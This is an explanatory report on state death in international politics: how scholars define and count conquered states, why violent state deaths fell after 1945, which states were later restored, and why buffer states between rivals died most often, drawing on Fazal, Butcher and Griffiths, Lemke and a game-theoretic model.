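# State death by conquest and the decline of territorial annexation after 1945

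## What it means for a state to die

A state dies when it ceases to be an independent member of international politics. It may be conquered by a stronger neighbour, merge with another state by agreement, or break up into several new ones. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) estimates in *The Return of Conquest?* that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945. Such deaths almost stopped after 1945, and scholars still disagree about why and about how long the change will last.

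Theorists of international relations have often assumed that survival is the first aim of every state, but Fazal (2004) observed in *State Death in the International System* that nobody had systematically examined how often states fail to survive, or why. Counting state deaths requires deciding which political units were states and what sort of event ends one. Scholars can disagree about both, and because so few states died violently after 1945, a handful of disputed cases makes a large difference to the count.

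### Conquest, annexation, occupation and regime change

In international law, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's reference page *Failed states*, a state must have its own territory, people who live there permanently, a government that controls both, and the ability to deal formally with other states. Sovereignty is the authority that comes with statehood. It includes internal authority, the right to govern the territory without orders from outside, and external authority, the right to decide for itself whether to make treaties, join alliances and go to war. A state can lose its external authority and keep much of its internal authority.

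Conquest means taking control of territory by force, whether a strip of borderland or an entire country. Annexation is a government's formal declaration that territory it has acquired is now its own. Iraq conquered Kuwait at the start of August 1990 and announced its annexation within a week. Occupation is military control of foreign territory without a claim to own it. The occupying army may run the courts and collect the taxes, but the land still legally belongs to the state that lost control of it. In an imposed regime change, a foreign power replaces the government but leaves the borders unchanged.

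A single invasion can lead to conquest, annexation, occupation or an imposed regime. An army that captures a neighbour's capital and holds the country has conquered it. If the victorious government then declares the country a province, it has annexed it. If its generals administer the country without such a declaration, they are occupying it. If they hand the ministries to a friendly local party, they have imposed a new regime. Occupation and an imposed regime can be hard to tell apart, since a government installed by foreign troops often needs those troops to stay. Most disputes over particular cases are about this distinction.

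### Fazal's definition and the forms of death

Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Other scholars have adopted this definition, including Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) in *When States Die*. Fazal chose foreign policy over, say, taxation or policing because a country that concedes it can no longer act independently abroad has in effect ceased to be its own state. Lawyers use a similar criterion for state succession, which the entry in Oxford Public International Law (2017) describes as one state replacing another in responsibility for international relations, though they also apply the term when only part of a state's territory changes hands.

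Under this definition, a state can die while much of its domestic life carries on. Morocco is an example. The standard list of states, documented in the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), ends Morocco's membership on 30 March 1912, the day the sultan signed the treaty that made his country a French protectorate. The sultanate survived, but France took over its dealings with other governments.

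Many weak states follow the line of a powerful patron, some with very little choice, but keep their own foreign ministries and sign their own treaties. Because of the word "formal" in Fazal's definition, these states do not count as dead. This makes state deaths easier to identify and date, but it leaves out a good deal of real subordination.

States die in several ways. In the simplest, one state conquers and absorbs another, as Italy did with Albania in April 1939. Colonization is also a case of this. A second way is prolonged military occupation, where a foreign power takes over the government without claiming the land. American officers ran the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924, and the Dominican state returned within the same borders when they left. States have also ended by voluntary union with another state, as Baden and Württemberg did when they entered the German Empire in January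 1871, and by dissolution, as Czechoslovakia did when it split in two at the end of 1992. Dissolution fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the states that take over control of foreign policy did not exist before.

Fazal groups conquest and occupation together as violent state death. States that die in the remaining, "voluntary" ways may still act under pressure. Baden and Württemberg, for example, joined an empire under the Prussian king five years after fighting Prussia and losing.

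### Which political units count as states

Most statistical work on state death starts from the Correlates of War list of states, which covers the period since 1816. Before 1920, a political unit counts as a state if it had more than 500,000 people and both Britain and France maintained diplomatic missions there, headed by at least a chargé d'affaires (the lowest rank of head of mission). From 1920 on, it counts if it was a member of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or if it had more than 500,000 people and received diplomatic missions from any two major powers.

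J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who developed these rules, wanted to restrict the list to states large enough to be "a player more than a pawn" in world politics. They measured size by population because no state can survive without some minimum of people, because population often goes along with other kinds of national power, and because it was one of the few measures with adequate figures over a long period. A threshold of one million would have excluded Paraguay, Albania, Hanover and several others for the whole period from 1816 to 1919. Singer and Small made Britain and France the gatekeepers, reasoning that most other governments followed their lead on recognition before the First World War. After the war the two countries no longer had such influence, and membership of an international organization was a convenient substitute. It also let in some very small states, including Kuwait,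 which is on the list only by that route.

Singer and Small set the formal criteria aside in a few cases. India was a member of the League of Nations, but they excluded it from their list of states for the 1920s and 1930s because Britain controlled its foreign policy. They also excluded Manchukuo, the state that Japan set up in north-eastern China in 1932, and wartime Slovakia, which more than 25 states had recognized. They judged that neither had a meaningful foreign policy of its own; Slovakia had signed its freedom of action over to Germany. Their test for listing a state therefore resembles Fazal's test for state death, except that with Manchukuo they considered who was actually in charge rather than the formal position.

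A government may keep fighting from exile or from a corner of its territory after an invader overruns its state. The project keeps such a state on its list as long as the government can field an independent force of at least 100,000 in active combat. Belgium and Serbia met this requirement in the First World War. In the Second, the Dutch and the Poles did not, and the Free French met it only when Charles de Gaulle's troops helped to liberate Paris in 1944.

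Critics of the list object mainly to its coverage of the years before 1920. In *The Diplomatic Representation (DipRep) Codebook*, Teorell (2022) notes that Argentina declared independence in 1816 but enters the list in 1841. This late entry is less serious than the omissions outside Europe and the Americas, where Britain and France often dealt with established governments for decades without opening a mission. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) criticize both the requirement that states have relations with London and Paris and a size rule that disqualifies many mid-sized states.

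The recognition rule severely affects a count of state deaths. If a colonial power destroyed an independent kingdom that was not on the list, no state death is recorded, and the Correlates of War Project classes the fighting as an "imperial" war rather than a war between states. Fazal therefore loosened the rule for her 2007 book in *State Membership in the International System*. She included any unit above the population threshold that had concluded a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, and she searched archives in both countries for the treaties. The change added a number of states and gave many others earlier entry dates. Britain, for example, had signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Nagpur but never established diplomatic missions in them before it took them over.

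### Measuring the risk

The number of state deaths is a poor measure of risk because the number of states has changed so much. There were about a third as many before 1945 as there are now. Researchers therefore count deaths per state-year, where a state-year is one state existing for one year. If ten states each survive for fifty years, and two others each exist for five years before a neighbour conquers them, there are two deaths in 510 state-years.

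Dividing deaths by state-years gives the hazard, which is the chance that a state alive at the start of a year will die during that year. A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. In an invented example, states between two rivals accumulate 2,000 state-years and suffer 20 deaths, or 10 deaths per 1,000 state-years. All other states accumulate 10,000 state-years and suffer 40 deaths, or 4 per 1,000. The hazard ratio is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5. A state between rivals is therefore two and a half times as likely to die in any given year, even though the other group lost twice as many states. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means that the first group is safer.

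Fazal used event history analysis, a family of methods built for this kind of question. The researcher follows each state from the year it enters the list to the year it dies or the year the data end, so that states still alive at the end count for the years they have survived. In the commonest version, the Cox model, the hazard for a state in year *t* is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, *x* is 1 for a state between rivals and 0 for any other, and β is the number that the researcher estimates from the data. When one group's hazard is divided by the other's, the baseline cancels and leaves e^β, the hazard ratio. Further terms for military power or alliances go into the exponent in the same way, which lets the researcher compare states that are alike in those respects.

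A hazard ratio measures relative risk, so a ratio of 2.5 can still describe a very small risk if the baseline is low enough. When there are few state deaths, reclassifying two or three of them can also change the ratio noticeably.

In the Correlates of War files, a state that leaves the list and later returns has two separate records. Fazal likewise treats a resurrected state as a new case. According to unsigned student notes on her 2004 article, Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, the reason is to avoid hindsight, since nobody could know when Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939 that a Polish state would return.

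### Hard cases after 1945

Kuwait in 1990 meets every part of the definition. Iraq took the whole country by force and annexed it, and the emir's government fled abroad. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991 and, in Fazal's words, "restored Kuwaiti independence", which implies that Kuwait had lost it. On this reading, Kuwait was conquered and then resurrected about seven months after the invasion. But Fazal also calls the invasion "thwarted", and someone who thinks of death as permanent might prefer to call it a failed conquest.

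South Vietnam died violently and was never restored. North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in April 1975, and the two countries formally merged in 1976. Fazal names the takeover as one of the few territorial conquests of the post-war decades, but the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group that compiles data on political violence, lists Vietnam among "(re)unifications", next to Germany and Yemen. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second leaves out how the unification came about. Calling it a state death assumes that South Vietnam was a state and not one side in a civil war. South Vietnam never held a seat in the United Nations, so under the Correlates of War rules its claim to statehood rests on its population and the diplomatic missions it received from major powers.

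East Germany died peacefully, by voluntary union. Its elected parliament voted in August 1990 to join the Federal Republic, and the union took effect on 3 October. Control of East Germany's foreign policy passed to Bonn without an invasion. The Correlates of War list ends the membership of both German states on 2 October 1990, although the Federal Republic kept its constitution, government and alliances. Counting every exit from the list as a death would therefore wrongly include the Federal Republic.

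Hungary and Cambodia are harder to classify. After a revolution broke out in Budapest in the autumn of 1956, the Soviet Union sent in troops to stop Hungary from leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. It installed a friendlier government and claimed no territory. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, drove out the Khmer Rouge and installed what Fazal calls a puppet government. Its only territorial claim was to some disputed islands in the Gulf of Thailand. Fazal cites both cases as examples of interference without an attempt to redraw boundaries, and she does not call either a state death. In this report's terms, both are imposed regime changes.

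The formal reading is defensible for Hungary, which kept its own foreign ministry and its place among the recognized states. Crump (2016), in *The Multilateralisation of Soviet Bloc Security*, argues from archival evidence that Moscow had been trying since Stalin's death in 1953 to give Eastern European leaders more room for manoeuvre, and that it is a mistake to see them as mere puppets. But a state that cannot leave an alliance without being invaded has lost control of its most important foreign policy decision. According to the Knowt notes, Fazal included the Soviet satellites only when she reran her analysis under a different assumption as a robustness check, and her main findings held.

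Cambodia comes closer to death, because Vietnamese troops stayed for about a decade and the new government depended on them. If Singer and Small's reasoning about Manchukuo applied to states already on the list, Cambodia would be a strong candidate for removal.

Fazal writes that the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, which followed the invasions of 2001 and 2003, "qualify as violent state deaths", though she stresses that the United States wanted to topple the regimes, not take territory. Iraq is the clearer case because an American-led body, the Coalition Provisional Authority, governed the country from the spring of 2003 until June 2004, which makes the formal loss of control easy to identify. By Fazal's definition, Iraq died without any change to its borders, much as the Dominican Republic had in 1916.

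An interim government under Hamid Karzai took office in Afghanistan in December 2001, within weeks of the Taliban's fall. Foreign governments had helped choose it and foreign troops protected it, but it was an Afghan government with its own foreign minister. It is hard to see what principle would make Afghanistan a state death and Cambodia a regime change. Of the six cases here that involved force, anywhere from two (South Vietnam and Kuwait) to all six count as violent deaths, depending on where a researcher draws the line.

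A state can lose territory without dying. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and has taken more Ukrainian territory since, but Ukraine has kept its government and army and still chooses its own allies. In E-International Relations' interview *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), Fazal described Russia as "nibbling at parts of Ukraine" and guessed that the Western response would have been much stronger had Russia tried to take the whole country. A state can also die without being annexed, as Iraq did in 2003. State deaths and annexations therefore need separate counts, since a decline in one does not by itself establish a decline in the other.

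### Why a collapsed government is not a dead state

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and for years nobody governed the whole country. Under Fazal's definition, the state survived, because no other state gained the control over foreign policy that Somalia had lost. Other governments still treated Somalia as a state within its old borders, and when a new Somali government formed, it could take up the country's existing seat at the United Nations. In everyday speech, the collapse might still pass for the death of a state, and it has puzzled lawyers. Moscoso de la Cuba, writing on state collapse, asks whether a state that loses its government, one of the conditions of statehood, is still a state.

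Researchers who study state collapse usually distinguish it from state death because a state can collapse without ceasing to exist. *PITF* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff 2019), the coding guide of the Political Instability Task Force, records state failure as a set of events inside a country, such as ethnic wars and abrupt regime changes, that begin and end while the country continues to exist.

Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) rejects this separation. Lemke holds that a state exists wherever state-like institutions control a populated territory, whether or not anyone recognizes them, and that it dies when that control ends. By this definition, Somalia died in 1991. He also counts "territorial contenders", units that govern land without recognition; Gleditsch, in a note on the book, gives Somaliland as an example. The strengths of this approach are that it tracks who actually governs, does not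 depend on the diplomatic habits of Britain and France, and includes many more cases. But it groups civil wars and internal collapse with invasion, which makes it less suited to a study of conquest.

Iraq died in 2003 under both definitions. It meets Lemke's because the invasion dismantled the institutions that governed the country, and Fazal's because another state had taken over its foreign policy.

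## How many states died, and how many came back

Fazal has published two main counts of state deaths, one for her 2004 article and one for her 2007 book. The student notes on the article list 50 deaths among the 202 states that existed between 1816 and 2003. Thirty-five of these deaths were violent, and the other 15 states ended by union or dissolution. The last death in the table occurred no later than 1992, so the count includes neither Afghanistan nor Iraq.

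For the book, Fazal used her own revised list of states and counted more deaths. Linda Kinstler (2026), in the Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות* ("How States Die"), reports 66 deaths, most of them violent, among 207 states by 2000. Kinstler writes that all 207 existed in 1816, but this is probably a slip, since the Correlates of War list that Fazal started from has only about two dozen states for those years. The 207 must be all the states that existed at any time since 1816. Fazal's book has only five more states than the article but 16 more deaths, so the two counts probably differ in more than the added states, perhaps in how they treat states that died and returned.

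The share of states that died depends heavily on which states are counted. It is a quarter in the article and nearly a third in the book, but Fazal observes in *State Death* that half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. The countries of 1816 have been at risk for two centuries, and they included German and Italian states that later disappeared into larger ones. The 207 states, by contrast, include dozens of former colonies that became independent after 1945, when the risk was already low. Fazal's 2022 estimate is that a quarter of all states died violently before 1945, whereas the quarter in the 2004 article covers deaths of every kind up to 2003.

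### The rate before and after 1945

Fazal writes that from 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, when there were about a third as many states as now. That comes to about 43 deaths in 130 years. If some 65 states existed in an average year, the rate was about 5 deaths per 1,000 state-years. A state that faced this risk every year had roughly a 40 percent chance of dying within a century. Among today's 195 or so states, the same rate would mean about one death a year.

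According to Fazal's 2004 abstract, violent state death "virtually ceases" after 1945. The student notes give a hazard ratio of about 0.06 for the post-war period, so the yearly risk of violent death fell to about one-seventeenth of its earlier level. Fazal's later writing yields four violent deaths after 1945: South Vietnam in 1975, Kuwait in 1990, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. A stricter definition lowers the number to two, and a looser one that includes Hungary and Cambodia raises it to six.

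By a rough calculation, this choice makes little difference to the size of the decline. If 70 percent of the deaths before 1945 were violent, as in the 2004 count as a whole, the earlier hazard was about 3.5 violent deaths per 1,000 state-years. Between 1946 and 2022 there were perhaps 150 states in an average year, or about 11,500 state-years. Two violent deaths in that period give a hazard of less than 0.2 per 1,000, and six give about 0.5. The hazard therefore fell by between 85 and 95 percent.

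Some post-war conquests are missing even from the longer version of this list because the victims did not qualify as states at the time. Tibet had governed itself for nearly four decades when China's army took control in 1950 and 1951, but the Correlates of War list of states omits it. East Timor declared independence nine days before Indonesia invaded in December 1975, but it does not appear on that list until 2002. Adding both would raise the post-war total to eight at most. Similar omissions affect the nineteenth-century count far more.

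### The states missing from the nineteenth century

The Correlates of War list has 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219, according to an Asian Review of Books review of their 2025 book *Before Colonization*. Griffiths (2025) recalls in *Colonization* that their first attempt at a dataset began with a book about the stamps of nineteenth-century states that no longer exist.

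Griffiths and Butcher published the first version of the International System(s) Dataset in 2013. It contained 363 states, 100 of them new cases. In *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, Butcher and Griffiths (2020) lowered the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000. They also required a state to have autonomy over a specific population and sovereignty that was either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors in its region. These criteria yielded 482 states between 1816 and 2016. Fewer than 200 states exist today, so nearly 290 of the 482, or about 60 percent, must have ended in one way or another.

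The codebook gives start and end dates for the 120 states added in the second version. All of them ended before 1945, and 118 ended before 1914. More than fifty ended between 1881 and 1911, when European powers divided up most of Africa and completed their conquests in South-East Asia. Benin's end date is February 1897, when a British force captured its capital. Sikasso, in what is now Mali, ended on 1 May 1898, when French troops stormed the city. Fazal's average of one state death every three years would imply about ten deaths worldwide over those three decades.

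Colonial powers did not destroy all of these states. Seventeen of the 120 were small German or Italian states, and most of them ended in 1866, when Prussia brought northern Germany into a federation under its leadership. Others fell to non-European neighbours. Siam conquered Vientiane in 1827, the Yoruba city-state of Ibadan destroyed its rival Ijaye in 1862, and the ruler of Kabul took Herat in 1863.

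Leaving out colonized states lowers the number of deaths before 1914 and also reverses the trend in the number of states. That number rises over the nineteenth century on the Correlates of War list, as new countries in Latin America and the Balkans gain recognition, but falls on Butcher and Griffiths's list until the two converge around the First World War. If about 65 states were left by then, the world had a net loss of some 150 since 1820, or about three every two years. The number of deaths must have been higher, because new states were also forming.

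The 120 added states are not good evidence of the death rate by themselves. The older lists already included every state that still exists, so a state newly found in the archives has almost certainly died. The count for 1820 is better evidence because it includes both the states that survived and those that died.

One could also object that many of the added units were too small or too loosely organized to be states. New Zealand accounts for five of the 120. Four Māori polities are listed as ending on 28 October 1835, when northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence, and a single state of New Zealand then lasts until February 1840, the month of the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. One colonization is thus counted as five endings, four of which were mergers on paper. Gianyar, a small kingdom on Bali, has three entries and is therefore counted as ending three times.

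It is also hard to define independence for some states. In their 2025 book, Butcher and Griffiths distinguish "billiard ball" states, which had a central government and clear borders, from "bull's-eye" states, where the ruler's authority weakened with distance from the capital and could overlap with a neighbour's. Fazal's definition suits billiard ball states. If a small kingdom sent tribute to two larger ones and made its own arrangements with a third, there may be no date on which it lost control of its foreign policy.

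The datasets also define "violent" differently. Fazal counts a state's death as violent if it came by conquest or occupation. Butcher and Griffiths count it as violent only if people were killed, and they separately record whether the state ended by colonization, conquest or partition. A state that surrendered to an ultimatum with almost no fighting, as Latvia did to the Soviet Union in June 1940, still died violently in Fazal's sense.

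The standard list misses many conquests, even if we exclude many states for being small or doubtfully independent. Counting these conquests sharpens the contrast with the period after 1945, but part of the later decline could reflect a shortage of easy targets, because conquerors had already absorbed most of the weakly defended states outside Europe by 1914. The best counterevidence is that decolonization created dozens of new and often weak states after 1945, and almost none of them has died by conquest.

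### Territorial contenders

Lemke also expands the population of cases by counting territorial contenders, which international relations datasets have left out because they lack diplomatic recognition (Lemke and Crabtree 2020, *Territorial Contenders in World Politics*). The best-known example is the Islamic State, which once governed large parts of Iraq and Syria.

*Territorial Contenders* (Lemke and Crabtree 2019), an article for a general audience, describes 187 contenders within the borders of 62 sovereign states. The average contender had about 1.5 million residents and 9,000 troops, so many were well above the population threshold for the Correlates of War list. About 80 percent experienced armed conflict, and many ended when the government of the surrounding state defeated them.

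Lemke and Crabtree say contenders outnumber sovereign states by three to one. The ratio appears to compare all 187 contenders, whenever they existed, with the 62 states that contained them. By their figures, the average sovereign state had 0.44 contenders within its territory at a given time, so the ratio does not describe the world at any one moment.

Contenders tend to be short-lived. The data contain 1,942 yearly observations, an average of just over ten years per contender. If all 187 had ended by the end of the data, the hazard would be about 96 deaths per 1,000 contender-years, nearly twenty times the rate for recognized states before 1945. Some contenders still existed at that point, so the true rate is lower, but it is still higher than the rate for recognized states.

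Lemke's 2025 book uses data on contenders going back to 1810, according to Gleditsch. Lemke reports that stronger states were no less likely to die, and that states that won conflicts did not survive longer. Gleditsch adds that defeat did raise the risk of death. These results are compatible, since losing a war could destroy a state even if winning it would do little to help the state survive. The book's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) supports the claim that buffer states died more often. Another chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), finds a post-war decline in deaths only among contenders, in a sample limited to the developing world.

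Lemke counts a state death when a territorial contender replaces a country's government. Gleditsch also asks whether the same should apply when a movement that holds no territory overthrows a government. If so, state death would become harder to distinguish from revolution, and the total would grow again for reasons unrelated to conquest.

The main lists compare as follows.

| List | Who is on it | Units | Known endings |
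|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, as in Fazal's 2004 article | Before 1920, states with over 500,000 people and missions from Britain and France | 202 (1816–2003) | 50, of which 35 violent |
| Fazal's revision for her 2007 book | As above, but a treaty with Britain or France is enough | 207 (to 2000) | 66, most of them violent |
| Butcher and Griffiths, version 2 | Autonomous units with at least 10,000 people and accepted sovereignty | 482 (1816–2016) | Nearly 290, of all kinds |
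| Lemke and Crabtree | Unrecognized units that control territory and people | 187 | Many, often by military defeat |

Fazal's revised list and Butcher and Griffiths's dataset are the most useful for studying conquest. They cover the colonial period much better than the original list does, and they leave out most of the internal wars that dominate the history of territorial contenders.

### Diplomatic recognition and survival

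The choice of list also matters because recognized states were more likely to survive. Fazal found that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had signed commercial treaties with imperial powers such as Britain and France were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, which hosted consulates and embassies from the same powers. Trade relations by themselves gave little protection. Fazal describes a hierarchy of recognition that signalled which states other powers regarded as legitimate targets of conquest.

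Her main examples are the Indian states that had treaties with Britain but no British missions. Many Indian leaders understood the treaties as recognition of their statehood. Britain annexed Sindh in 1843 and Punjab in 1849, after wars with both. It annexed Nagpur without a war in 1854, after the ruler died without a son and the British refused to accept an adopted heir.

For the years before 1920, the original Correlates of War list includes only states that had both a British and a French diplomatic mission. Fazal's finding suggests that states without these missions were the most likely to be conquered. If so, the list omits many of the states at greatest risk, and a hazard of state death calculated from it will be too low for those years.

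It is harder to establish whether embassies protected states. A government that planned to take over a country had little reason to treat it as an equal, so the absence of an embassy may have been a sign that a takeover was already planned. Location and strength could also explain part of the pattern. Most Latin American states were far from the European armies that might have conquered them, and the Ottoman Empire was large enough to make conquest difficult. Recognition also failed to protect Korea, which had treaties and foreign legations in its capital when Japan took over its foreign relations in 1905, and Ethiopia, which was a member of the League of Nations when Italy conquered it in 1936.

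There are still reasons to think recognition had some effect of its own. Resident diplomats reported home, protected their own citizens and trade, and gave their governments a stake in what happened to the host country, so a conqueror had to reckon with other powers' objections as well as the local army. Territorial contenders, which have no recognition and die quickly, are a less helpful test because each holds land that an established government claims, often with that government's army close by. This would shorten a contender's life whatever its diplomatic standing.

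### The states that returned

About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, according to Fazal. Many of the returns date from the Second World War. Norway, the Netherlands, Greece and Yugoslavia all left the Correlates of War list after German invasions in 1940 and 1941, and all were back on it by 1945. Kinstler objects that such a dataset makes it seem as if these countries had vanished, along with their citizens and territory. They did lose their independence, but the figure of one half counts countries that regained their governments after four years, when the occupier was defeated, together with the Baltic states, whose half-century under foreign rule was very different.

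Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of resurrection. An occupier that meets resistance has to pay for garrisons and police, and it cannot rely on local officials to carry out its orders. Resistance that fails for decades can still matter if enough people want their own state when the occupier weakens. Invaders find it difficult to judge in advance how strong resistance will be. Fazal writes that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims.

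The Baltic states show how long nationalism can take to restore a conquered state. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Armed partisans fought on in the forests after the Second World War, but Soviet forces had largely destroyed them by the early 1950s. National feeling survived in the three languages and in family memory, and became a mass movement again in the late 1980s, after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed political control. All three countries were independent again by September 1991. The United States gave them some help by never formally recognizing the annexation, which President Franklin Roosevelt had refused to accept even when this threatened to delay an alliance with Moscow.

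Kuwait was independent again within seven months, and resistance inside the country had little to do with the outcome. Kuwaitis resisted the occupation, but a much larger Iraqi army held the country until an American-led coalition drove it out. Powerful states were willing to fight for Kuwait at once, but no government was prepared to go to war with the Soviet Union over the Baltic states, which had to wait until Soviet power gave way. Nationalist resistance is probably most important in cases like theirs, where no other country intervenes and the people of the dead state must outlast the conqueror.

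The proportion of states that return also depends on which list is used. Colonial rule ended the independence of Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, and all three later regained it. But of the 120 states that Butcher and Griffiths added in their second version, only Fiji, New Zealand and Tonga are independent countries under the same names today. The land of Benin now belongs to Nigeria, and Sikasso is a city in Mali. When the European empires withdrew, they generally handed over power within colonial borders, which often enclosed several former states. Counting all of these losses would put the share of resurrections well below one half.

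South Vietnam is the only clear case of a whole state that died by conquest after 1945 and has not returned. Most people on both sides of the old border regarded themselves as Vietnamese, so North Vietnam could appeal to the national feeling that an occupied people would normally direct against a foreign ruler. Many South Vietnamese still opposed the communist government, and large numbers fled abroad.

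## Why states between two rivals died most often

Some recognized states ran a much greater risk of conquest than others, which Fazal explains mainly by geography. A buffer state lies between two lasting rivals, as Belgium did between France and Germany. The term dates from the late nineteenth century, when writers applied it to Afghanistan, which separated British India from the Russian Empire. Fazal argues that although both neighbours benefit from having a buffer, they may destroy it because each fears that the other will do so first.

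### Why rivals destroy a state that both find useful

Fazal assumes that each rival would accept the buffer's independence. A neutral country between them keeps their armies apart, gives each some warning of an attack, and spares both the expense of a garrison there. Efremova (2019) argues in *Small States in Great Power Politics* that a small state in this position can even ease the rivalry between its larger neighbours.

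Each rival also fears that the other will conquer the buffer. The conqueror would gain the buffer's people, taxes and industry, and could station its army on the other rival's border. Both rivals would therefore much rather leave the buffer independent than let the other take it.

This fear is hard to remove because neither rival can credibly promise to hold back. Each has reason to doubt that the other will keep its promise once breaking it becomes tempting, since no court can force a great power to honour a treaty the way a domestic court can enforce a contract. Prussia was one of the powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914.

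Each rival may seize a buffer state between them to stop the other from doing so, even if both would prefer to leave it independent. A state with only one strong neighbour may also be in danger, but that neighbour has no competitor, so it has no reason to hurry. Fazal therefore expects buffers to die more often than other states.

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that both rivals would be content with an independent buffer. An expansionist government may want the territory whatever its rival intends. But if greed were the only motive, buffers should die no more often than other weak neighbours, and perhaps less often, because attacking one is likely to provoke the other rival. An unusually high death rate among buffers would therefore be some evidence that fear matters too.

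### A game between two rivals

A hypothetical game shows how much fear is enough to destroy the buffer. Rivals A and B each choose whether to seize the buffer or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A seizes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both rivals do best when both hold back. If A were sure that B would hold back, A would hold back too, since that yields 3 and seizing yields 2. If A were sure that B would seize, A would also seize and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual seizure are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each rival expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game.

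Suppose A thinks that B will seize with probability *p*. Holding back gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*). Seizing gives 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 2 − *p*. Seizing is better when

2 − *p* > 3 − 3*p*, or *p* > 1/2.

A therefore seizes the buffer once it thinks B is more likely than not to seize it. B reasons the same way, and its estimate of what A will do depends partly on what it thinks A expects B to do. A false rumour of mobilization can be dangerous even if A knows it is false, because A may doubt that B knows this too.

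The threshold of one-half depends on the payoffs. If A's payoff from seizing the buffer alone were 2.8 instead of 2, A would seize it whenever the probability that B would seize exceeded one in six. If A's payoff when B alone seized the buffer were 0.8 instead of 0, A would hold back until that probability passed five in six. A flat country with good roads to A's capital is more dangerous to lose than a mountainous one, so terrain can affect how nervous the rivals are. If the payoff from seizing alone were above 3, each rival would seize whatever it expected the other to do. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which greed is enough to explain the outcome.

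Real rivals face this choice repeatedly. The buffer survives only if both hold back every time, so a single panic can end it. Rivals can also agree to divide the country between them. This is often easier to carry out than a promise of restraint, since each side gets its share at once and can check that the other has taken no more than agreed.

### When the conqueror must face the other rival

The game above ends when a state seizes the buffer. *Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers* (Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2022) models what might happen next. It places three states on a line, with a passive state in the centre and an aggressive one at each end. In the first stage, each aggressive state decides whether to attack the centre. If one captures it, the two aggressive states then share a border, and either can start a war in which the winner takes all three territories.

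Each side's chance of winning that war equals its share of the total military effort, and effort costs money. If a unit of effort costs the captor *c*₁ and the other rival *c*₂, and the three territories together are worth *W*, the captor can expect a payoff of

(*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂))² × *W*.

The other rival's expected payoff is the same formula with *c*₁ on top. The side with the cheaper war effort therefore does better.

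In one case that Doğan and colleagues examined, the centre is worth 100, and holding it doubles the captor's cost of effort from 1 to 2, perhaps because the captor must garrison it. Suppose each rival's own territory is worth 50, so that *W* is 200. In a war, the captor would expect one-ninth of 200, or about 22, and the other rival four-ninths, or about 89. The other rival would attack, because 89 is more than the 50 it already has. Each rival can foresee that capturing the centre would leave it with an expected 22 instead of 50, so neither captures it.

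The result changes if the rivals' own territories are worth much less or much more. If each is worth 10, a captor would still expect about 13 from the resulting war, so capturing the centre is worth the risk. If each is worth 500, the other rival would risk too much by fighting and would let the captor keep the centre. If we ignore the fixed cost of declaring war, the buffer is safe in this example when each rival's territory is worth between about 14 and 400.

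In general, the buffer in Doğan and colleagues' model is certain to survive only if any captor would then be attacked and fight at a disadvantage. No such peace is possible if capturing the buffer makes the captor militarily stronger. That is close to the situation Fazal describes, in which each rival fears that conquest will strengthen the other. But the two accounts differ about what the rivals want. In the model, each rival would take the buffer if it could keep it safely, and the threat of a counter-attack deters it, which a promise cannot do in Fazal's argument.

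Doğan and colleagues also calculated the outcome for 60,000 combinations of values. The buffer survived in peace in about 25 percent of them. In 43 percent, at least one rival attacked the buffer, but its capture would not lead to war between the rivals. In 32 percent, a capture could lead to such a war. These percentages depend on the values chosen and are not estimates of how often each outcome has occurred. As historical parallels, they offer Switzerland for a buffer that survived and the Far Eastern Republic for one that disappeared without a war between the rivals. That republic had separated Soviet Russia from Japanese forces, and Soviet Russia absorbed it in 1922.

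In this model, the state in the centre cannot arm, find allies or play its neighbours off against each other, though real buffer states have tried all three.

### How Fazal tested the argument

To identify buffer states, Fazal started with a list of rivalries from the political scientists Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl, who usually count two states as rivals if they have had at least six militarized disputes over at least twenty years. A dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a war. According to the student notes on Fazal's 2004 article, she drew lines on a map between the outer borders of each pair of rivals and treated any state inside the area they enclosed as a buffer. Her list of buffers included Poland, Belgium, Korea and Jordan.

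She excluded rivals with an ocean between them. This seems sensible for most of the period, but under her definition the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union created no buffers in Europe, even though their armies faced each other across a divided Germany. Her method also misses some states that lay between colonies. Siam, for instance, lay between British Burma and French Indochina but was thousands of miles from Britain and France themselves.

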